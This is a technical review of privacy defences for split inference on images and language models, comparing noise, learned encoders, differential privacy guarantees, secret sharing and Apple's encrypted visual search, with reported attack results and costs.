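Ryu and colleagues used the 2019 search to attack their noisy features and judged the results mainly by eye. With a split after the third layer, the reconstructions changed with ε as follows:

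| Dataset | Reconstructions looked meaningless | Reconstructions showed the original |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | up to ε = 200 | some pictures from ε = 500 |
| Traffic signs | up to ε = 200 | from ε = 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | up to ε = 500 | by ε = 2,000 |
| STL-10 | almost entirely, even at ε = 1,000 | not at the budgets above |

A small amount of noise defeats this attack. At ε = 200, the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of about 1.4% of the clipping bound, and at ε = 500 about 0.6%. But the bound is roughly the size of the largest entry in a typical feature, so the noise is larger relative to most other entries.

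The measurements don't fully agree with what Ryu and colleagues saw. Structural similarity, averaged over 100 pictures, rose sharply from ε = 500 on all four datasets, including the two whose reconstructions still looked meaningless at that budget. The reconstructions apparently began to recover information about the pictures before people could recognise them.

A stronger attacker might recognise the picture at a lower ε, since Lei and colleagues' results suggest that a better model of images could substantially improve the search. The threshold between ε = 200 and ε = 500 therefore applies only to the 2019 attack on these small pictures and does not establish a safe privacy budget.

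### Noise on a language model's features

Text gives an attacker an advantage that pictures don't, because each token (a word or part of a word) comes from a fixed list, while a pixel can take many similar values. An attacker who recovers a token's vector only approximately can still pick the right token.

Fan attacked models whose first five blocks ran on the user's device. Without a defence, nearly all recovered tokens were correct. Fan then added Gaussian noise to the features and asked GPT-4o to rate the model's answers from 0 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and style. The table shows the share of recovered tokens that were correct and the average answer rating for two small models given general questions.

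| Variance of the noise | Qwen3-0.6B: correct tokens | Qwen3-0.6B: answer rating | Falcon3-1B: correct tokens | Falcon3-1B: answer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 3.07 | 95.8% | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 | 78.7% | 0.53 |

No noise level in this test gave both privacy and useful answers. For Qwen, the noise that hid the prompt reduced the rating for accuracy alone from 2.10 to 0.05. For Falcon, the strongest noise ruined the answers and still left most of the prompt readable. Patients' questions to doctors gave similar results. With a variance of 0.1, 96.8% of the tokens recovered from Qwen were correct. Fan suggests that medical terms are easier to recover because few other tokens have similar vectors.

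Fan concludes that noise strong enough to protect the prompt destroys the model's usefulness, but the test doesn't fully establish this. Qwen's results change entirely between the two highest noise levels, which differ by a factor of ten, and Fan tested no levels between them. Fan also added noise to existing models without noise-aware training, which can recover much of the lost accuracy. The noise levels don't correspond to any ε because Fan did not clip the features.

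Other work supports the finding that weak protection fails on text. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts almost perfectly from the features of several open language models. Their attack remained effective against defences that add noise to the features or shuffle them, and it broke three published systems that relied on shuffling. *Cascade*, an account by Ritual, the company behind a related defence, explains that shuffling fails because two different prompts practically never produce the same features, even after shuffling, so the attacker can still tell which prompt fits.

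Much stronger noise does protect against an attacker who adapts. In tests of *SpliTEE* (2026), a system that combines secure hardware with differential privacy, only 12.7% of the recovered tokens were correct at ε = 1, even when the attacker knew how the noise worked. Some of those tokens matched only because unrelated prompts share common words. An attacker who ignored the noise did only slightly worse. Repairing the recovered text with GPT-5.4 raised the share of correct tokens from 72% to 89% when there was no noise, but brought no meaningful improvement at ε = 1.

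The formal guarantee predicts this result at a small ε. At the large budgets that many split systems use, the attacker's skill still matters.

### Deeper splits

Defenders can also move the split point to a later layer, which reduced leakage in all of these studies, but less against stronger attackers. On undefended CLIP, the structural similarity of reconstructions by the 2019 search fell from 0.89 at the earliest split to 0.39 after layer 12. With Lei and colleagues' attack, it fell only from 0.96 to 0.67. Qiu and colleagues' score fell from 0.945 to 0.697 across three split points in ResNet-18.

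Language models leaked at every depth Fan tried. In a test where the device also removed the smallest half of each feature's entries, 99.8% of the recovered tokens were correct when the device ran two blocks and 77.7% when it ran seven. A reader could probably still follow a prompt with three-quarters of its tokens correct, so running more blocks on the device is useful alongside another defence but a poor substitute for one.

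### Dividing a feature among servers

All of these attacks assume that one server receives the whole feature. *From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from PAN's designers) proposes PrivDFS, a system in which no server does. The device runs one light layer, scrambles the result into three shares and sends each to a different server. Each server processes its share and returns a partial result, and the device combines the three into a prediction. The protection depends on the servers not pooling what they receive.

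Liu, Wen and their co-authors compared PrivDFS with ordinary split inference and with Shredder, which learns its noise. Their attacker could query the device's layers and trained a diffusion model on pictures similar to the users'. Lower similarity between the attacker's reconstructions and the users' pictures means better privacy.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 similarity | CelebA accuracy | CelebA similarity |
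|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 0.95 | 91.3% | 0.84 |
| Shredder | 92.4% | 0.78 | 90.8% | 0.62 |
| PrivDFS, one of three shares | 92.5% | 0.43 | 90.8% | 0.13 |

With six servers, an attacker who controlled three of them did hardly any better, reaching a similarity of 0.44 on CIFAR-10 and 0.13 on CelebA. The protection depends on the scrambling as well as the division, since similarity on CIFAR-10 was 0.89 when the device only shuffled the channels and split them among three servers.

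The CIFAR-10 result is less reassuring than the one for faces. Its similarity of 0.43 is above 0.3, the level below which He and colleagues counted a reconstruction as unrecognisable. Training PrivDFS against a simulated diffusion attacker helped considerably. It lowered similarity from 0.47 to 0.27 for an attacker with pictures from the users' own dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy.

An attacker with unlimited data of that kind is harder to stop. Liu and colleagues give different users different secret keys, which change how the device scrambles the feature. An attacker who had trained on the victim's key reached a similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.19 for one who had trained on a different key. The keys stop an attack on one user from working on users with other keys, but they don't protect a user whose device the attacker can query freely. Supporting more keys also lowers accuracy,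 from 91.1% with two keys to 85.0% with 16.

None of these tests gave the attacker the parameters of the device's layers. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that knowing them can help an attacker a great deal, and a provider who trains the whole system would have them. Liu and colleagues also report that a single share classifies CIFAR-10 pictures no better than chance. They seem to have measured this with the existing system, so a new classifier trained on one share might do better.

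Ritual proposes a similar division for language models, splitting a prompt's tokens among several parties, because a party that holds all the features can recover the prompt even if they have been rearranged. For both pictures and prompts, the user has to trust that the parties are independent, and three servers rented from one cloud company might not be.

### Comparisons at equal accuracy

A defence can look strong simply because it gives up more accuracy. To compare two defences fairly, a study should adjust them until they are equally accurate and then attack both in the same way. *SIMBA* (Singh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) makes such comparisons easier with a benchmark that puts various attackers and ways of hiding features into a common framework.

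A few of the results above come close to this standard. DISCO and NoPeek differed in accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points at their strongest settings on CLIP, and neither was clearly more private. On DINOv2, NoPeek was slightly more accurate and protected pictures better. Shredder and PrivDFS were almost equally accurate on both datasets. PrivDFS was much more private, but it needs three independent servers, while Shredder needs one.

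For language models, Fan's results allow a comparison between Gaussian noise and Fan's own defence, PriPert, on Qwen3-0.6B with general questions. PriPert removes some of the feature's entries, which it chooses to make reconstruction as inaccurate as possible.

| Defence | Average answer rating | Rating for accuracy alone | Correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 94.5% |
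| PriPert, 70% of entries removed | 2.63 | 1.82 | 18.0% |

PriPert hid far more of the prompt at the same average rating, though its answers were less accurate, which was offset by higher ratings for relevance, clarity and style. The trade-off was worse on Falcon3-1B, where removing half of the entries left 58.5% of the recovered tokens correct and lowered the average rating to 1.19.

PriPert may also have succeeded partly because the attack wasn't fully adaptive. Fan argues that the attack already copes with removed entries because its similarity measure is insensitive to zeros. But Lei and colleagues used the same kind of measure against DISCO, and their attack on CLIP failed until they explicitly accounted for the channels that DISCO had discarded.

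None of these comparisons includes noise calibrated to a stated ε or an encoder trained to hide a named trait. They also measure only reconstruction, so they can't show which defence best prevents someone from guessing a user's identity or race.

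## Whether a useful feature can carry a strong formal guarantee

Failed attacks can't prove that a feature is private, so some researchers have asked what formal guarantee a feature can have. A strong guarantee conflicts with a correct answer because local differential privacy makes all inputs hard to tell apart, including those the server needs to distinguish, such as tea and coffee. At ε = 0.5, a server choosing between the two can be right at most 62% of the time.

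The shopper doesn't mind if the server can tell tea from coffee, but wants to hide the difference between two photographs of tea taken in different kitchens. An ideal encoder would erase that difference and preserve the distinction between tea and coffee. Several theorems limit how close a real encoder can come to this ideal.

### Two photographs with the same label

*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies encodings of training data. The owner of labelled examples transforms them and publishes the result, and anyone can then train an ordinary network on it. The attacker picks two inputs with the same label, receives an encoding made from one of them, and must identify which one.

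Their most general theorem covers any encoder that transforms a whole dataset of n examples. It assumes that networks trained on the result answer a yes-or-no question with at least 51% accuracy, and that the encoder gets information about the question only from the data. An attacker can then find two datasets that differ in one example, and tell their encodings apart with a probability of at least about 1/2 + 1/(3n). The bound depends on n because changing one example at a time can turn a dataset that teaches one rule into a dataset that teaches the opposite rule. The encodings of the first and last datasets must be distinguishable, so at least one of the single-example changes must make a slightly detectable difference.

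With 1,000 examples, this attacker is right 50.03% of the time. Differential privacy allows that accuracy even at an ε of 0.0013. The theorem therefore rules out secrecy as strong as encryption, but not ordinary private training.

Another of their theorems is closer to split inference, because the attacker receives the encoding of a single input. It assumes that one encoder serves many tasks, as ARDEN's fixed phone layers do. Suppose the server can train classifiers that answer m different yes-or-no questions from the encoding, each with an error rate of r. The attack then works as follows:

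1. Take two random pictures with the same label, and look up the true answers to all m questions for picture A.
2. Put the m questions to the classifiers, using the encoding.
3. Guess picture A if the share of answers that differ from its true answers is below a threshold q. Otherwise guess picture B.

If the encoding came from A, the average share of differing answers is r, so the share reaches q at most r/q of the time. If it came from B, the answers have little to do with A's, and a suitable q keeps false matches to 1%. The attacker therefore says "A" more often when A is right than when it is wrong, by a margin of at least

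0.99 − r/q.

With 100 independent, evenly balanced questions, q can be 0.38. If the classifiers are wrong 10% of the time, the margin is 0.73 and the attacker picks the right picture at least 86% of the time. A classifier that only recognises tea couldn't tell the two pictures apart, since both show tea. The attacker succeeds by using the same encoding to answer the 99 other questions as well.

A designer can avoid this attack by building the encoder for one task. In the extreme case, the encoder sends only the correct label, which is perfectly accurate and gives the attacker no way to tell two photographs of tea apart. But Carlini and colleagues prove that an encoder can approach this ideal only if an almost perfect classifier for the task exists. If the encodings of all tea photographs look alike, a classifier must be right equally often on each of them. Anyone could then encode a photograph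 many times, take the classifier's majority answer, and nearly always be right. In their example, no efficient method can learn the task with more than 95% accuracy, so a private encoding would allow little more than 50% accuracy on encoded inputs, which is close to guessing.

That result is less severe than it sounds, because the test lets the attacker choose the pictures. An encoder that sends only a label, and is right 95% of the time, fails if the attacker picks one tea photograph that the encoder labels correctly and one that it labels as coffee. For most pairs of tea photographs, the encoder would send the same label, and the attacker could not tell them apart.

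These theorems don't fully support Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that a useful encoding can't have a strong differential privacy guarantee. In the example with 100 questions, an 86% success rate rules out any ε below about 1.8, but answering a single yes-or-no question with 90% accuracy already requires an ε of 2.2. Carlini and colleagues also say that their theorems don't rule out encodings that resist reconstruction, so bounds on reconstruction error may still be possible.

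Even so, an attacker who can tell encodings apart may also be able to recover the original data. Carlini and colleagues broke InstaHide, a scheme that blends private images with public ones and then flips the signs of pixels at random. Its designers had published a challenge with 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images. The attackers removed the signs, trained a network to recognise when two encodings shared a source image, grouped the encodings, and solved for the originals, recovering nearly identical copies of all 100.

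### A feature that reveals only the answer

Stadler and colleagues examine the promise behind many learned encoders, that a feature can contain what the task needs and nothing else. They turn this promise into a condition with a level γ. For every attribute S of the input, an attacker who has the feature Z and the correct label Y must satisfy

Pr[guess S correctly from Z and Y] ≤ 2^γ · Pr[guess S correctly from Y].

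The condition allows for whatever can be inferred from the answer alone. In the face photographs, for example, the label "attractive" correlates with gender, so a service that learned only that label would still learn a little about gender.

They measure a feature's usefulness by the gain in accuracy on the task, using the same formula as in their experiments. Their main theorem assumes that every label has some chance of being correct for every input. Under this assumption, a feature whose usefulness exceeds γ must leak more than γ about some attribute. For example, if a server uses the feature to answer an evenly balanced yes-or-no question with 90% accuracy, the usefulness is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85. The feature must therefore make an attacker at least 1.8 times as likely to guess some attribute correctly.

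The proof starts from a formula for the largest gain over all attributes when the attacker doesn't know the label:

log₂ Σ_z max_x Pr[z | x].

The attacker's largest possible gain is the sum, over all possible features z, of the probability of z given the input x most likely to produce it. If the attacker knows the label, only inputs that could have that label are considered. But when every input could have every label, this excludes no inputs, so the largest gain stays the same. The server's gain in guessing the label can't exceed this maximum either, because the label also depends on the input. The argument doesn't depend on how the encoder was trained, so no training method can avoid the limit.

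The leakage formula does not measure how much harm the leak does. Suppose a phone runs the whole network and sends one bit, its best guess at the answer, which matches the true label 99% of the time. The formula gives a leakage of exactly 1, which means the attacker's chance of guessing some attribute could double. For a very specific attribute, that may be an increase from one in a billion to two in a billion. An attacker who already knows the label learns, on average, only 0.08 bits of information about the photograph from the phone's guess.

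The theorem therefore proves that some leak exists, but not that the leak is harmful in practice. The experiments on face photographs are better evidence of practical harm, because the attackers learned recognisable traits such as gender.

### Whether encoders escape the cost of differential privacy

Supporters of least-privilege features hoped these would reduce accuracy less than differential privacy does. Stadler and colleagues prove that any feature with local differential privacy also meets the least-privilege condition. Under local differential privacy, no input makes a feature more than e^ε times as probable as another input does, so the sum in the formula above is at most e^ε. With ε defined in the usual way, this gives γ = 1.44ε.

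The limit on usefulness therefore applies to both kinds of feature. Stadler and colleagues conclude that least-privilege learning can't serve as an alternative to differential privacy that loses less accuracy. This gives reason to doubt that an encoder can be useful and leak nothing beyond the answer.

However, the least-privilege condition and local differential privacy can reduce accuracy by different amounts even when they share an upper limit. The phone that sends one bit has γ = 1 and 99% accuracy. The corresponding privacy budget is ε = 0.69, at which local differential privacy allows at most 67% accuracy on the same question. The least-privilege condition is weaker because it averages over the population instead of protecting every pair of inputs, and a designer who accepts this weaker protection can keep accuracy much higher.

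### Certain labels and a short list of secrets

The theorem has an exception when the input completely determines the label, as a barcode determines the number it encodes. Whether a face is smiling is not such a label, because people may disagree about it. When the exception applies, the phone can compute the label and send only that, which gives γ = 0. But the phone then has to run the whole classifier, and the server is useful only for a later step, such as finding shops that sell the tea.

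A small amount of label noise can also change the theorem's result without much change in the actual risk. If the phone's one-bit answer always matches the label, its leakage is 0. If the two differ once in 1,000 cases, the leakage jumps to 1, although the bit then adds only about 0.01 bits of information on average.

Supporters of encoders can also reply that users care about only a few attributes. The condition treats every property of a photograph as a secret, even the colour of a tablecloth. Stadler and colleagues accept that protecting a narrower set of attributes might allow a better trade-off, but this would require different mathematics and give up the promise to reveal "nothing else". If identity is unrelated to the answer, their theorem doesn't rule out an encoder that removes it.

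This reply is reasonable as long as the designer's claim is equally narrow. In the face experiments, suppressing one trait left others exposed, so a claim to protect privacy in general would need much more evidence.

### Adding up the budget across a feature

Noise appears to offer the general guarantee that encoders lack. Ryu and colleagues found that an ε between 100 and 200 tended to give a good balance between accuracy and protection. Those privacy budgets are very large even at face value, and the way Ryu and colleagues add noise makes the total ε much larger.

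Each entry lies between −B and B after clipping and gets Laplace noise of scale 2B/ε. For two inputs whose features have the values zᵢ and zᵢ′ at entry i, the probabilities of any noisy value differ by a factor of at most

exp(ε · |zᵢ − zᵢ′| / 2B) ≤ e^ε,

because the two values are never more than 2B apart. The server receives all d entries, however, and each has independent noise, so the factors multiply:

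exp(ε · Σ|zᵢ − zᵢ′| / 2B) ≤ e^(dε).

If every entry can change, the budget for the whole feature is dε. Ryu and colleagues define sensitivity as the sum of the differences over the entire output. That sum can reach 2dB, so by their definition too, a total budget of ε would require d times as much noise as they add.

| Split point | Entries, d | Total at stated ε = 5 | Total at stated ε = 100 | Total at stated ε = 200 |
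|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 98,304 | 491,520 | 9.8 million | 19.7 million |
| After layer 2 or 3 | 65,536 | 327,680 | 6.6 million | 13.1 million |

Bringing the total down to 100 at the third split would require a noise scale about 1,300 times the clipping bound, which would almost certainly make the prediction useless.

These totals are worst cases, and the features of two real photographs differ by less than the totals assume. Suppose they differ by 1% of B in each entry, with a split after the third layer and a stated ε of 100. The formula then gives a total privacy loss of at most about 33,000, and the average loss over the random noise is about 7,000. A server that had both photographs could tell with practical certainty which one the phone had processed. The reconstruction attack that failed at this noise level was a harder task, because it had to recover the picture without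 candidates to compare.

### What may differ between neighbouring inputs

Ryu and colleagues took their method from Wang and colleagues, who designed ARDEN and might have had a narrower guarantee in mind. ARDEN's definition protects inputs that differ in one "data item". Wang and colleagues say that the meaning of "item" depends on the application, and suggest that for text it could be five consecutive words. They don't define an item for photographs, but ARDEN masks items individually, using an array the same size as the input, so an item seems to be a single value in the picture.

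Under that reading, the stated budget of 3.7 for house numbers applies to photographs that differ in only one value, so it wouldn't hide a face or a kitchen. The proof doesn't fully establish even this guarantee, because it covers a single output number and one pixel affects many. If all three layers on the phone use 3 by 3 filters, a pixel influences a 7 by 7 patch in each of 64 channels, or 3,136 entries. Clipping can spread the change further, because a pixel that alters the largest entry can change the scaling of all the others.

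The proof has another weakness when the phone adds noise before its last layer. In that case, the proof treats the remaining layers as linear, an approximation that works only if the noise is small. Wang and colleagues didn't need this approximation, because the post-processing property ensures that those layers can't weaken a guarantee that already holds.

If neighbouring inputs can be any two photographs, the entries' budgets add up as in the table above. Ryu and colleagues say their third split matches ARDEN's, so a budget of 3.7 per entry would total about 240,000. Neither reading gives a useful limit on what the server can learn about a whole photograph.

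Wang and colleagues have other evidence that their noise protects users. They trained a network to remove the noise and restore the pictures, and at the noise level used for handwritten digits, the network could hardly reconstruct them. This test provides useful empirical evidence, like the evidence for encoders, but it doesn't support the stated ε.

### Official guidance on judging a guarantee

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for NIST, the US standards agency, contains advice that fits this problem. NIST published the final version, with more precise language, in March 2025.

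The draft describes ε ≤ 1 as strong protection in most cases. Many deployments use values between 1 and 20, where the protection depends heavily on the situation. Experiments have found that the higher values in this range don't always give meaningful privacy. Ryu and colleagues recommend budgets five to ten times the top of that range, even before summing over the entries.

Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy more important than ε in many ways. The unit specifies what may differ between two neighbouring inputs. For a smart electricity meter, a guarantee for single readings hides any one reading, but the data can still reveal a household's habits. To test whether a unit is suitable, they suggest writing down two hypotheses that an attacker would like to tell apart and checking whether the corresponding data are neighbours.

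For the shopper, the two hypotheses might be that the photograph shows their own kitchen or that it shows a stranger's. The stated ε doesn't apply to these two photographs if neighbours are defined as differing in a single pixel. Defining any two photographs as neighbours makes the guarantee cover the right harm, but the designer then has to calculate ε for the whole feature.

The draft also warns against directly comparing guarantees that have different units. Ha and colleagues' guarantee at ε = 10 is much stronger than ARDEN's at a stated ε of 3.5, despite the larger budget, because it covers a whole feature and any two inputs. ARDEN's 79.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore can't be compared directly with the 58% that Ha and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness.

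### When a large budget is still informative

Even a large ε for the whole feature can protect a secret that is hard enough to guess. Under local differential privacy, an attacker's chance of guessing a secret can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. ε must be below about 23 to rule out identifying one person with certainty among eight billion equally likely candidates. The threshold is about 177 for a random 256-bit cryptographic key visible in a photograph. At ε = 100, the guarantee would protect the key but might not protect the identity of a person in the same photograph.

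A large budget can also give useful protection to inputs with similar features. With Laplace noise, the privacy loss shrinks in proportion to the distance between two features. If the budget for the greatest possible distance is 100, two features 1% of that distance apart have a budget of 1. If an encoder maps photographs of tea in different kitchens to nearly the same feature, the noise could effectively hide which kitchen a photograph shows. The designer can measure the distance between the features of sample pairs and calculate an exact guarantee for each pair, but would need to test whether other kitchens are equally well protected.

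Within one study, ε is also a reliable way to compare noise levels if the network, clipping bound and unit stay the same. Halving ε from 200 to 100 doubles the noise, regardless of how strong a guarantee either value provides.

The range that Ryu and colleagues found workable doesn't give a useful formal guarantee for whole photographs. With a split after the third layer and a stated ε of 100, the total ε of 6.6 million would allow the server to learn more than nine million bits, while an uncompressed picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains only 24,576. The bound therefore doesn't rule out perfect recovery of the picture, and noise at this level is only an empirical defence.

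## What noise, encoders and encryption cost on a device

A phone can add noise with little computation and change its strength immediately, but the noise doesn't always protect much. Most of the work falls to the provider, who usually has to retrain the server's layers to tolerate the noise. A learned encoder takes more work on both sides, because the provider has to train one for each task and the phone has to store it and run it on every input.

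### Time, storage and energy

In *Selective semantic state editing for private edge-cloud inference in SLMs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from ARDEN's designers, timed several defences on a small language model that sorts blog posts by topic. A laptop processor ran the first six of the model's 12 layers, and a graphics processor acted as the server. The attacker tried to infer the writer's gender from the features.

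| Defence | Device time per post | Topic accuracy | Attacker's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.79 ms | 47.7% | 66.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 1.87 ms | 44.5% | 65.6% |
| Learned noise, modelled on Shredder | 2.04 ms | 46.8% | 63.8% |
| Learned editing | 4.60 ms | 46.9% | 62.3% |

Learned editing, the paper's own method, uses a small network to score how much each token's vector reveals about the private trait. The device then shifts the riskiest vectors towards safer ones, taken from the same text and from a stored set of 256. The language model stays unchanged, but the provider still needs examples labelled with gender to train the editing.

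Gaussian noise added 0.08 milliseconds to the device's work, and editing added 2.81. Editing kept more accuracy than Gaussian noise and hid gender better, though the protection was modest. About 55% of the writers in the test set were men, so an attacker who always guessed "man" would probably not do much worse than 62%. The server's layers were the same for every defence, so Gaussian noise was tested without the benefit of noise-aware training.

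Liu and colleagues measured PAN's encoders on a Xiaomi Mi6, a phone from 2017.

| Application | Time per input | Storage | Energy per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 26 ms | 135 KB | 0.8 mJ |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 31 ms | 198 KB | 1.6 mJ |
| ImageNet photographs, five classes | 102 ms | 310 KB | 3.2 mJ |
| Everyday sounds | 42 ms | 213 KB | 1.8 mJ |
| Human activity | 27 ms | 269 KB | 0.9 mJ |

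Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since all five encoders together take about 1.1 MB. They are small partly because they have no fully connected layers, which goes against He and colleagues' advice to keep at least one such layer on the device. The delay of 102 milliseconds per picture matters more for live video, where it would limit the phone to about ten frames a second.

The energy figures look too low, because 3.2 millijoules over 102 milliseconds is an average of only 31 milliwatts, and a busy phone processor usually draws far more. Even if the true energy use were 30 times as high, the phone could encode more than 400,000 photographs on one charge. Sending the features would use more energy.

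The phone never has to train an encoder. Liu and colleagues did that on a server with four graphics processors.

### More layers on the device

A later split usually leaves less for an attacker to find, but the device has to do more of the computation. Jeong and colleagues measured this with ResNet-18, using their encoder trained with noise. The server had to recognise a person's gender, and the encoder had to hide their race.

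| Split after | Operations per picture | Memory | Task accuracy | Attacker's accuracy on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2 | 1.31 billion | 2.6 MB | 88.1% | 22.4% |
| Block 3 | 1.92 billion | 10.6 MB | 89.1% | 19.5% |
| Block 4 | 2.52 billion | 42.7 MB | 88.3% | 15.6% |

Moving the split from the second block to the fourth nearly doubled the computation and took 16 times as much memory. It also lowered the attacker's accuracy by about seven percentage points and left the server with only the last layer to run.

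The shallower split reduced privacy but hardly changed task accuracy. When Maeng and colleagues held the bound on reconstruction error constant, the shallow split reduced accuracy instead. A designer who can run only a few layers on the device therefore has to accept a loss of either privacy or accuracy.

Choosing a more efficient network can help more than moving the split. Jeong and colleagues also tested MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, with all but its last few layers on the device. It needed 0.36 billion operations and 4.0 MB, recognised gender 90.1% of the time and limited the attacker's accuracy to 22.2%. This is about the same privacy as ResNet-18 split after its second block, with less than a third of the computation.

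With large language models, communicating over the network can take longer than running the device's layers. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) split the Mistral 7B model between a desktop graphics card and a rented cloud server. The desktop kept the first and last layers, so neither the prompt nor the answer left it as text. Every new token required a round trip to the cloud, which took 77 of the 120 milliseconds per token. Keeping one more layer on the desktop added about 3 milliseconds.

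Keeping the first eight layers on the desktop instead of the first two lowered the share of tokens an attacker recovered from 59% to 35%. But the attacker had only about 880 training examples, and the results varied by about ten percentage points between runs. Fan's stronger attack still recovered 78% of tokens from a different model after seven layers. Cunningham also assumes that the cloud operator doesn't have the desktop's layers. With a public model like Mistral, that is true only if the user fine-tunes those layers privately.

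The same desktop card could run all of Mistral 7B at about 39 tokens per second, compared with about 8 when the model is split. Splitting a language model therefore makes most sense when the device can't hold all of it.

### Adapting to a model the user cannot change

Noise-aware training requires access to the server's layers, which users of a closed commercial model don't have. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* describes an alternative called SALT, in which the device corrects the feature before sending it. If z is the feature from the fixed device layers, the device computes

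z + S(z),

where S is a small trainable network called an adapter. During training, the server calculates how changes in the feature would affect the task error and returns this gradient, and the device uses it to adjust S. The provider doesn't have to change the model, but it does have to return gradients, which an ordinary prediction service doesn't do.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the adapter was about 88% when Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 was added to the feature. Without the adapter, accuracy fell below 50% at a standard deviation of 1.1. Noise made an attacker's reconstructions equally poor with and without the adapter, but that attacker had trained on features without noise or the adapter. The corrected feature also has no size limit, so the adapter may have learned to make it larger relative to the noise, which would help an attacker as well as the server.

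SALT also used an adapter to personalise a model for a user who needed only five of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Accuracy on those classes rose from 88.1% to 93.8%, and training the adapter took 65% less time than retraining the device's layers. The adapter has 443,000 parameters and needs about half as much computation as the largest set of device layers tested. The training times come from a workstation graphics card, so a phone would probably take much longer.

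Training also causes a lot of traffic, because the device sends a feature and receives a gradient of the same size for every picture in every pass. With 25,000 pictures, about 20 passes and 8,192 numbers of 32 bits each per feature, this comes to about 34 gigabytes, which would take 56 minutes on the 80-megabit connection SALT assumes. SALT reports seven minutes, apparently from confusing bytes with bits. If the training pictures are private, each noisy copy of a picture's feature uses up more of the privacy budget.

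### The case for hiding every feature

Seo and colleagues use a definition of federated inference that excludes both noise and learned encoders, because the server can read the features these methods produce. The best argument for this strict definition is that an attacker can learn anything from a readable feature that the server can, and the server's operator can store the feature until a better attack appears.

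A server that computes on data its operator can't read avoids this problem, and only the phone can read the answer. The designer doesn't have to list the user's secrets or add noise to the feature. The same methods can also hide the provider's model from other parties.

Seo and colleagues built a system of this kind, FedSEI, using secret sharing. To hide the number 7, using arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 99, a phone could send 52 to one server, 81 to another and 74 to a third. The shares add up to 207, which wraps around to 7, but someone with only two of them learns nothing about the hidden number. Model owners divide their parameters in the same way.

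The servers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply two of them. Checking whether a hidden number is negative, as most image networks do after each layer, takes many exchanges because the servers have to work through the number's bits.

The table shows how long three servers took to process one picture with LeNet, a small image network, and with ResNet-18. In the three-model columns, the servers ran three separately owned models and averaged their predictions.

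| Location of the servers | LeNet, one model | LeNet, three models | ResNet-18, one model | ResNet-18, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data-centre zone in Stockholm | 0.3 s | 1.0 s | 6.2 s | 18.5 s |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 9.1 s | 27.9 s | 43.9 s | 131 s |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 84 s | 263 s | 366 s | 1,086 s |

Seo and colleagues rented very small servers, and faster ones would shorten the times in the first row. Faster servers would help much less over long distances, where most of the delay is waiting for the network. Between Seoul and Stockholm, where a round trip takes about 250 milliseconds, one LeNet took 73 seconds, as long as about 290 round trips. At 20 milliseconds each, that many round trips would mean about six seconds of waiting.

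The servers also exchange a lot of data, and for a fully connected layer the traffic grows with the square of the layer's width. The phone sends little data. With 64-bit numbers, the three shares of a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture total about 74 kilobytes.

Combining models usually improved accuracy. Three LeNets trained on very different parts of CIFAR-10 were 34% accurate on average, and averaging their predictions raised this to 51%. But with five models and more uneven data, averaging gave 29%, below the best single model's 41%. Seo and colleagues measured accuracy separately from the timed secure runs, so these figures don't show whether the approximations in secure computation change any predictions.

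The picture stays secret unless all three servers pool their shares. A phone could prevent this by acting as one of the servers, but it would have to do its part of the computation and wait through hundreds of exchanges. A noised or encoded feature is far more practical for a shopper who wants an answer within a second.

### Apple's encrypted photo search

Homomorphic encryption lets a single server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result. Apple uses it in Enhanced Visual Search, which labels landmarks in people's photo libraries:

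1. A model on the phone finds a part of the photo that may show a landmark and turns it into a vector. Similar places have similar vectors.
2. The phone compares this vector with a stored list and picks the section of Apple's database that is most likely to contain the landmark.
3. It encrypts the vector and sends it with the section's number, through a relay run by another company that hides the phone's network address.
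4. The server calculates how similar the encrypted vector is to each landmark in that section, and returns the encrypted scores.
5. The phone decrypts the scores and chooses a landmark, with the help of clues such as the photo's location.

The server can read the section number, which could reveal roughly what the photo shows. Phones therefore send enough fake queries along with the real ones to give each user's photo library differential privacy with ε = 0.8. An observer who starts out thinking two possible libraries are equally likely could become at most about 69% confident in the right one, ignoring the small constant δ. The fake queries increase traffic but don't make any answer less accurate.

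According to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, the feature works without Apple learning about the information in users' photos. This is nearly right, but the section numbers can reveal a little. The protection also depends on the relay hiding the phones' addresses from Apple and on many phones sending queries in the same period.

*Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (Rishi and Mughees, 2025) compares this design with an earlier one that uses encryption alone and searches the whole database. The paper's figures are for a test database of 3.2 million entries and assume 10,000 processor cores.

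| Design | Traffic per query | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption alone | 17.4 MB | 909 |
| Apple's design, including fake queries | 0.56 MB | over 25,000 |

Phones could avoid sending queries by storing the database themselves, but 50 million entries would take up 12 GB. Apple's features that use homomorphic encryption run on more than a billion devices, so the method is practical for at least some tasks.

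Visual search suits the method unusually well because the server can compare two vectors just by multiplying encrypted numbers by known ones and adding the results. This is much easier under encryption than running a neural network. The phone runs the neural networks itself, so the design doesn't help a device that is too weak to run them. Phones also send their queries at random times within a period. The delay is fine for labelling a photo library in the background, but the shopper looking up the tea might not want to wait.

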